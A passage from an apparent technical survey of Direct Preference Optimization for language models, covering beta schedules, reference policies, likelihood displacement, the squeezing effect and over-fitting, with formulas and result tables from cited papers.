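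The DPO margin can be a poor guide to ability. Across the 13 runs of LLaMA-2-7B, the final margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91. The logic test had so few questions that this is weak evidence about reasoning in general, but it is another reason not to choose β by the training metric alone.

### Changing beta during training or for each pair

As a pair's margin grows, its weight in the gradient, σ(−β · M), shrinks. Adaptive methods change β in response to such quantities. β-DPO uses statistics of the current margins, while ε-DPO tests how small perturbations of β would affect a pair. LSC-DPO tries to hold the weight roughly constant. After each step, with m as the average margin in the batch, it updates

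new β = β · exp[−η · (β · m − z)].

In the main experiments, η is 0.1 and the target z is about 0.4. The controller lowers β when β · m is above 0.4 and raises β when β · m is below it, which keeps the weight near σ(−0.4), or 40%. Qu and colleagues prove that the controller is locally stable when η · z is between 0 and 2.

LSC-DPO had the highest win rate at every initial β in the table. It reached 22.7%, compared with 19.1% to 20.3% for fixed schedules that moved β between the same two endpoints, so the feedback seems to help. But adapting β does not always help, since β-DPO did worse than standard DPO at an initial β of 0.01.

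LSC-DPO also changes DPO's target. In standard DPO, β · M converges on the reward gap implied by annotators' choices. LSC-DPO instead pushes the average of β · M towards 0.4, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 60%, even if annotators prefer the chosen responses 90% of the time. If the average margin M reaches 100, β must fall to 0.004. The KL penalty therefore weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, and the final policy depends more on when training stops than on any β chosen in advance.

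He and colleagues instead give each pair its own β before training. Three language models rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are in the label, both from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the two ratings and sets

β(pair) = 0.03 + 0.27 · size · confidence.

A pair with a clear factual error, with ratings of 0.8 and 0.9, gets a β of about 0.22. A pair with a debatable difference in style, with ratings of 0.2 and 0.5, gets about 0.06. The aim is to train harder on the factual error, and at first this works because that pair's gradient is about four times as large. AdamW can't remove this difference when both pairs are in the same batch.

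At the optimum, the effect reverses. Suppose annotators prefer the factually correct response in one pair 90% of the time and the better-styled response in another 60% of the time. With the same β for both pairs, the first optimal margin would be 5.4 times the second. With a separate β for each pair, the optimal margins are about 9.8 and 7.1, a ratio of only 1.4. Short training is therefore more likely to show the intended effect than training to convergence.

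Setting β separately for each pair gave mixed results. Compared with DPO using the best single β of the three tried, the best per-pair schedule scored 1.07 percentage points higher on Gemma 3 4B and 0.10 higher on Qwen3 4B, but 0.61 lower on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.34 lower on Mistral 7B. He et al. chose these schedules by their scores on the same benchmark, which favours their method. Their default schedule, which combines all the ratings, scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models with results. It beat random per-pair values on all three, so the ratings carry some information.

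### How seldom DPO reverses the reference model's rankings

Lowering β should make it easier for the preference data to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens. Its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. A model can rank a pair wrongly even when its implicit reward favours the chosen response, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference.

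Four openly available models trained with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42% on one dataset, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Using the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated that perfect training would usually give well over 90%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because they treated unanimous votes as almost certain preferences. Even so, the gap suggests that the optimum alone doesn't explain the low accuracy.

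They then trained three models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked which rankings changed. By the time Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

DPO corrects a pair only when the margin M exceeds c, the log-odds by which the reference policy favours the rejected response. The loss for the pair starts at 0.693 whatever c is, and it has to fall below −log σ(β · c) for M to exceed c.

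| Reference log-odds against the chosen response | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Loss needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (99 to 1) | 0.489 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.644 |
| 47 | 0.009 | 0.486 |

The reference log-odds in Yang and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of 47. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by that much, training must shift the log-odds towards the preferred response by a margin of 47 to correct the pair. At β = 0.1, this requires a nearly perfect fit. At β = 0.01, a much looser fit is enough, but the margin must still reach 47, so the lower β helps only if training gets that far. In Kruzhilov's sweep, which used a different model and dataset, the median margin was 49 at β = 0.01 and 19 at β = 0.075.

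A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good responses because ranking accuracy, like Yang and colleagues' condition, compares two exact texts. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the model's parameters were still close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving. Training the model to reverse the reference's ranking on more pairs can therefore make the responses it generates worse.

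### Choosing a different reference, or none

DPO rarely overturns the reference policy, so the quality of the reference can affect the result. Yang and colleagues' experiment with deliberately damaged references showed how much a bad one can harm the result. Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Arman Cohan found in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that a stronger reference can help, but only when it is similar to the model being trained.

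The DPO gradient may explain why the reference's similarity to the starting model matters. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, every pair starts with the same weight. With a different reference, each pair's margin starts at the difference between the two models' log-odds for that pair. If that difference is 40 and β is 0.1, the pair starts with a weight of 98% or 2%, depending on the sign of the difference. Training would then concentrate on some pairs and nearly ignore others for reasons unrelated to the annotators' preferences.

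SimPO drops the reference altogether. Its loss is

−log σ(β · m − γ),

where m is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus that of the rejected response, and γ is a target that β · m should exceed. Without a reference, the loss no longer measures distance from the starting model, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit how far the policy moves. The derivation from the KL-regularised objective no longer applies either.

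Dropping the reference policy seems to make little difference on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the scores that Qu and colleagues report. For the Arena-Hard rows, they ran a new evaluation of Llama-3-8B models that the SimPO researchers had released, using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
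| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B | 8.5% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26.4% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 9.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

SimPO wins two of the four comparisons with DPO and loses two. Surprisingly, both methods made the model worse on Arena-Hard. The original evaluation used an older judge that OpenAI has since retired, and Qu and colleagues caution that scores from the old and new judges may not be comparable. Even so, a gain that disappears when the benchmark and judge change is weak evidence for either way of handling the reference.

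### When the model supplies its own reference and data

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps a reference policy but updates it towards the current policy during training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens when developers do this repeatedly. In their model, the reference for each round is a blend of the current policy and the original reference, with a share a for the current policy:

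new reference(y) ∝ current(y)^a · original(y)^(1−a).

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and every round of DPO reaches its optimum, the effect is easy to calculate. Each round adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds of the blended reference. The log-odds eventually settle at

original log-odds + gap / [β · (1 − a)].

Refreshing the reference therefore has the same long-run effect as lowering β to β · (1 − a). Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, the original reference gives each response equally often, and β is 1. With a fixed reference, the policy produces A 60% of the time. With a = 0.5, it ends at 69%, and with a = 0.9 it ends at 98%, the same as a fixed reference with β = 0.1. If the new reference is the current policy (a = 1), the odds of A over B grow by the same factor every round, and the probability of B approaches zero.

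The current policy can also supply the responses that annotators compare. This doesn't affect the calculation above, because under Bradley-Terry the optimum doesn't depend on which pairs the dataset contains. But it matters a great deal when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the policy produces A too often. Most comparisons then involve A, so C wins most often and becomes more likely in the next round. Once C is common, B wins most often, and once B is common, A does.

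Chen, He and colleagues work this out mainly for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Its optimum is

opt(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response in the data. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the KL weight, so a large β there corresponds to a small β here.) Let s be the share of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source, and let each response in the cycle beat the next with probability 1/2 + c. If the original reference and the fixed source both give the three responses equal probability, the policy keeps oscillating when

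a² + s² · c² / (3β²) > 1.

For the 2/3 cycle, c = 1/6. With a fixed reference and data entirely from the current policy, IPO oscillates when β is below about 0.096. When a = 0.9, this threshold rises to 0.22. When a = 1, IPO oscillates at every β as long as the policy supplies some of the data.

DPO is more sensitive because, near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities. Repeating the calculation with DPO's loss raises the first threshold to about 0.38, so the usual β of 0.1 is well inside the unstable range. This assumes that each round reaches its population optimum, which real training often doesn't.

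Chen, He and colleagues ran simulations and did not train a language model. From human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, they built 4,924 sets of consistently ordered preferences and 118 sets with cycles, each over four responses. Raising a, raising s or lowering β made the cyclic cases oscillate more and the ordered cases concentrate on one response. The researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can create cycles that no annotator expressed. The simulations therefore show how the loop affects cyclic preferences, but not how often a real training run would encounter them.

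Developers can stabilise the loop by raising β, mixing in data from a fixed source, or tying the reference more closely to the original model. If they fully refresh the reference each round, starting from a more diverse model doesn't prevent the eventual collapse, because that model's influence fades. Keeping the original model as part of the reference limits the collapse, but any flaws in that model continue to affect the result.

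## Why the probability of preferred responses can fall during training

DPO can lower its loss while making both responses in a pair less likely, including the preferred one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It can be harmful because the lost probability may go to responses that annotators never compared.

### A loss that depends only on a difference

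Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses the same log-probability, −20. After some training, the chosen response has a log-probability of −25 and the rejected one −40. The margin M is 15, so β · M is 1.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. Yet the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before. The loss would also be 0.20 if the chosen response had risen to −5 and the rejected one had stayed at −20.

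*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme case with three possible responses. If a policy produces the chosen response 20% of the time, the rejected one never and the third 80% of the time, its DPO loss is zero. Supervised training on the chosen response would reach zero loss only if the policy produced that response 100% of the time.

Both probabilities also fall in real training runs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

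| Pass through the data | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Developers rarely train for more than a few passes, but *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply on test data after DPO.

In the first example, the two responses started with a combined probability of about four in a billion, so a user would not notice if they lost all of it. The fall matters because other responses depend on the same parameters. If the chosen response has ten tokens, a fall in its log-probability from −20 to −25 lowers the typical probability of each token from 13.5% to 8.2%. At each position, other tokens gain those five percentage points. Many similar responses can become less likely too, and together they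 may make up most of what the model used to write.

### How similar responses fall together

Let g(c) and g(r) be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss for one pair changes these log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g(c)|² − g(c) · g(r)

rejected: g(c) · g(r) − |g(r)|².

Here g(c) and g(r) are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Leaving out the step size, a small DPO update changes the margin between the two log-probabilities by |g(c) − g(r)|², which is never negative. But the chosen response's log-probability falls whenever g(c) · g(r) exceeds |g(c)|². For example, if |g(c)|² is 1, |g(r)|² is 4 and g(c) · g(r) is 1.5, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected one's by −2.5. However similar the gradients' directions are, this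 can happen only if the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's, because the dot product can't exceed the two lengths multiplied together.

Shared text makes the gradients more similar. If two responses open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the loss, so the loss does not penalise the opening for becoming less likely. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) suggested, according to Razin and colleagues, that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one response into the other.

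Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred response's probability can fall even when each response is a single token. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying that vector with its hidden state, an internal summary of the text so far. Training on one pair pushes the hidden state towards the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may favour a quite different token over the chosen one.

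For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", and the model gives them probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction (−1, −1). The log-probabilities then change in proportion to −0.1 for "No", −2.1 for "Never" and +1.9 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, but "No" becomes less likely and its opposite, "Yes", becomes more likely.

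Razin and colleagues observed this in small experiments where models had to say whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
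|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Much of this displacement is harmless, since a "yes" with a space in front means the same as one without. The reversals were also temporary. After five training steps, "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in all eight stable OLMo-1B runs trained to prefer "No" to "Never". By step 25, variants of "no" had replaced it. The experiment shows that displacement can happen with short responses and few examples, but it doesn't show that reversed answers usually last.

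### A similarity score for longer responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H(y) be the sum of the model's hidden states just before each token of response y. The score is

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|².

This is the same condition as the one on the gradients, but it uses hidden states instead. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats hidden states as if training could adjust each one freely, so its prediction needed an empirical test.

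Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by CHES score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. For all three models they tested, the probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. Edit distance did not predict these falls, which counts against *Smaug*'s explanation, at least for these datasets.

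The score partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of the two responses were positive. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, a pair with n(c) chosen and n(r) rejected tokens would score n(c) · [n(r) − n(c)], which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. The highest-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses, and one of the lowest-scoring pairs contained a 508-token crab bisque recipe and a 16-token non-answer. Some of the score's predictive power may therefore come from length rather than similar meaning.

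### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. When gradient descent pushes one token down, every other token's raw score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

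The table shows a single step of size 1 on four tokens whose scores can change freely.

| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A's probability rises by ten points, mostly at the expense of B and C. Pushing down A, the likely token, raises the probability of all the others. Squeezing should therefore be worst when other models or people wrote the rejected responses, because the policy being trained tends to assign such text a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", whose gradient stays too large even though the loss is already small.

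DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which complicates this account. At the first token where the responses differ, both pushes act on the same prediction, and the squeezing terms cancel if the scores can be adjusted freely. After that token, the rejected response continues from text that the chosen one doesn't contain, so only the downward push acts there. Squeezing at these later tokens can lower the chosen response's probability only through shared parameters, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of similar hidden states.

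Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, all the texts they tracked became less likely, including the chosen and rejected responses and paraphrases of both. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90.

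The model had become much more confident in the outputs it was already most likely to produce, whether or not annotators would like them. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two responses from each model. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

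The training lowered refusal rates instead of raising them. On the training prompts, Gemma's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these drops, because the training data didn't reward helpfulness as such.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The chosen and rejected responses were nearly identical refusals, but after DPO the model wrote the email. The models generated the pairs themselves, so squeezing should not be at its worst here, and the similarity between the responses is a better explanation.

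Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" ones, which came from a range of models and had human labels. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of chosen responses.

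| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. But the chosen responses still became much less likely after filtering. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Filtering also required discarding most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

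### When a fall is harmless

Some chosen responses should become less likely, because the KL-regularised optimum lowers the probability of every response with a reward below β · log Z. Take three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a reference policy that gives each a third, and β = 1. The optimum gives them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If a pair compares the second response with the third, annotators will usually choose the second, but its probability should still fall from 33.3% to 24.5%. This fall is correct only because the first response, which is better, gains probability. DPO can learn to favour the first response only if the data include comparisons with it, or if the model generalises correctly from other pairs.

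*From r to Q* (2024), a later paper by two of DPO's inventors and others, argues that a decline is normal after the usual preparation for DPO. For any policy, the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the reference policy is

Σ ref(y) · β · log[π(y)/ref(y)] = −β · KL(ref ‖ π).

DPO's implicit reward for a response is proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference policy, this reward starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves. Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical of the reference policy, so their average log-probability should fall during DPO. Tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts fit this argument. With fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards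 of chosen and rejected responses both declined. Without it, the rewards showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

The identity explains why the average falls but doesn't guarantee that better responses gain probability. *From r to Q* warns that lowering the probability of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses" could cause over-fitting.

A modest decline can even accompany better outputs. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses, then scored their outputs on 433 prompts with a proprietary reward model. Outputs scored best when the chosen responses had a middling probability rather than the highest. Models that gave those responses a somewhat lower probability wrote more varied text, while models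 that gave them a higher probability tended to recall facts better. These are correlations across training runs and checkpoints, so they don't show that lowering the probability improved the outputs.

Shi and colleagues identified two signs that the decline has gone too far. The first is that the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens starts to fall. Early in DPO training, this entropy rises as other tokens gain probability relative to those in the chosen response. It falls once those other tokens begin to dominate, and the win rate often peaks at about the same time. The second sign, which appeared with a hinge loss, is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may start mixing languages.

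Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Developers can't tell which has happened from the chosen response's log-probability. For Gemma, it fell by 59.2 when refusals became rarer and by 45.7 when filtering made them more common. Developers therefore have to examine what the model writes after training. This is easy when they only need to check whether it refuses, but much harder for open-ended requests.

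### Adding a likelihood term

A direct remedy is to add −λ · log π(chosen) to the DPO loss, where λ sets the strength of the term. According to Shi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 used such a term. *Smaug* proposed a variant that applies only when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. Some versions have guarantees when coverage is poor.

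The extra term raised the probability of the chosen responses in the refusal experiment, but raising it further does not always improve performance. Shi and colleagues tried four values of λ at each of three values of β. Performance barely changed when the term had little effect on the probability of chosen responses, and a larger effect could push that probability above the range where performance was best. The term also changes the training target, because it rewards imitating the chosen responses even when the KL-regularised optimum would make them less likely.

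### Changing the divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the KL penalty. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, ref(y). The KL divergence is then the sum of ref(y) · f(t) over all responses y, where f(t) = t · log t. f is lowest at t = 1/e, where the policy gives a response about 37% of its reference probability.

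The DPO loss follows from the KL-regularised objective, but it also follows from an objective that penalises only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the optimum of this second objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability. Because both objectives give the same DPO loss, minimising that loss doesn't rule out this outcome.

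Pipano and colleagues proved that f must have its minimum at t ≥ 1 to prevent displacement, but not that this condition is sufficient. They chose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives a loss they call SquaredPO. Its implicit reward is β · (log t)/t instead of β · log t, so the loss penalises further falls in the chosen response's probability increasingly heavily.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs with either DPO or SquaredPO. The probability of chosen responses fell with both methods, but much less with SquaredPO. With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch continued to become less likely in every later epoch, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The table shows win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

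| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but a model that had learned nothing would score 50%. Both methods used β = 0.01, which affects the two losses very differently. With SquaredPO, lowering a rejected response's log-probability by 5 adds about 7.4 to the difference in implicit rewards, which makes the loss almost zero. DPO would need a log-probability margin of about 740 to reach the same difference. SquaredPO may therefore have been stable mainly because its loss left little gradient to change the policy further. Comparing the two methods at equal distances from the reference policy would test this.

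### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Other remedies act on the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one fine-tuned only on chosen responses. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

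Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead multiply the rejected response's log-probability ratio by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(50 · [s − 0.10]),

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If s is 27%, the gate is practically 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. If s is 5%, the gate is about 0.08, so training mostly stops pushing the rejected response down. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a lower threshold. *ACPO* (2026) also scales down the rejected term, for models that handle images and text, and reports that chosen responses then stay fairly steady.

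Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M with Anthropic's data. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned starting model.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term for all pairs | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
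| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO, which gives implicit rewards a fixed target | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Gating kept a substantial margin and did the least damage to unrelated responses. But Cal-DPO came close without a gate, and IPO's squared loss removed most of the fall in the probability of chosen responses. Both train toward a fixed target instead of an ever-larger margin, so limiting the margin may account for much of the benefit. Ren and Sutherland's method didn't stop the probability of chosen responses from falling, although it had improved win rates in their tests. This is another sign that the chosen response's probability is a poor measure of quality.

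The change in the chosen responses' probability also varies widely between models and datasets. With ordinary DPO on Anthropic's data, their log-probability fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more likely even with ordinary DPO.

The evidence that gating improves the responses themselves is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared outputs on 30 prompts, and the gated models won 52% to 69% of the time in all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. Those combinations share the same few prompts, so the 32 results are far from independent.

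## Over-fitting and drift beyond the preference data

Assumption (d) is that the dataset contains enough labels and covers enough responses. If it has too few labels, DPO can turn a modest preference into an extreme one. If it covers too few responses, the loss doesn't determine how likely the rest should be, so training can move probability to text that no annotator has judged.

### When every label on a pair agrees

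Suppose every label on a pair favours response A. The loss for that pair is −log σ(β · M), which keeps falling as the margin M grows. Wills and colleagues prove more generally that the best prediction for a pair is the log-odds of its labels, which is infinite when they all agree. The KL-regularised optimum divides the reward gap by β, but an infinite gap stays infinite for any positive β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

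All the labels on a pair often favour the same response, even when people's preferences are mild. The table shows how often this happens, assuming the labels are independent.

| True preference | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

If annotators prefer the better of two responses 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51.2% of the time and all favour the worse one 0.8% of the time. With only one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, there can be no disagreement between labels, and 20% of pairs with this preference rate have the worse response marked as chosen.

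A large model can probably fit each pair separately, so similar pairs with different labels do little to limit over-fitting. The reward model in RLHF can over-fit in the same way because it minimises the same loss. But developers routinely clip or normalise its rewards before reinforcement learning, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. This keeps the gap between the two responses' rewards finite, whereas DPO has no separate reward to clip.

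### Keeping the margin finite

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023 to fix this problem. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that they start from a general objective: maximise an increasing function of the probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. If that function is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the optimum is the same as DPO's. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, and its derivation doesn't need Bradley-Terry.

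The IPO loss for a pair is (M − 1/(2β))², which penalises margins both above and below the target of 1/(2β). If the dataset contains only A and B, and a share p of the labels favours A, the loss is lowest at M = (p − 0.5)/β. The table compares the loss-minimising margins at β = 0.1.

| Labels favouring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

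In a toy problem with a few fixed options, Azar and colleagues found that DPO was prone to over-fitting and that IPO could avoid it. However, IPO only limits the effect of a wrong label. If a pair has a single label and that label is wrong, its target margin is still 5 in the wrong direction.

Soft labels keep DPO's logistic loss but treat each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. The margin that minimises the loss on a unanimous pair is then log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β, which is about 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. If annotators prefer A 80% of the time, setting ε to 0.2 gives a pair with a single label a margin of the right size, but the margin still has the wrong sign when the label is wrong.

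Early stopping leaves the infinite optimum in place but ends training before the policy gets far towards it. This helps because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so each further increase takes more steps. If the margin responds to the gradient at a constant rate, raising β · M from 0 to 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as raising it from 0 to 3. But the length of training then determines how far the policy moves, so developers need a reliable way to decide when to stop. Validation loss is not reliable for this purpose. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that the DPO checkpoint with the best validation loss was a worse model than other checkpoints from the same run.

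### A response that nobody compared

More labels on the same pairs would not stop the policy from drifting towards other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives A 45%, B 45% and C 10%. Annotators compare only A with B, and prefer A 80% of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss reaches its minimum of 0.500 whenever A is four times as likely as B. C doesn't appear in the loss, so every policy with that ratio has the same loss, whatever probability it gives C.

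| A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.6% | 19.1% | 4.3% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.61 |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 2.23 |

The first policy is the KL-regularised optimum if C is exactly as good as B. The third would be a very bad policy if C were nonsense. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a policy that minimises the DPO loss can divide its probability among responses outside the data in any way.

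Whether training finds such a policy depends on the model. If the model could adjust each response's score separately, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. The policy would end with probabilities of about 73% for A, 18% for B and 8% for C, so C would become slightly less likely. Language models can't adjust the scores separately, because all the scores depend on the same parameters.

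Even very small networks drift toward responses outside the preference data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 11% to 23%. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss) all moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair.

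Some drift is desirable, because the best response may be missing from the data. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose scores are a linear function of these features. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, β is 1, and annotators compare only the first two responses, preferring the second 80% of the time. Because the scores are linear, fitting this preference also makes the third response four times as likely as the second, so the trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 5%, 19% and 76%. This is an improvement if the third response is the best, but the training data would be the same if it were the worst.

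### Global and local coverage

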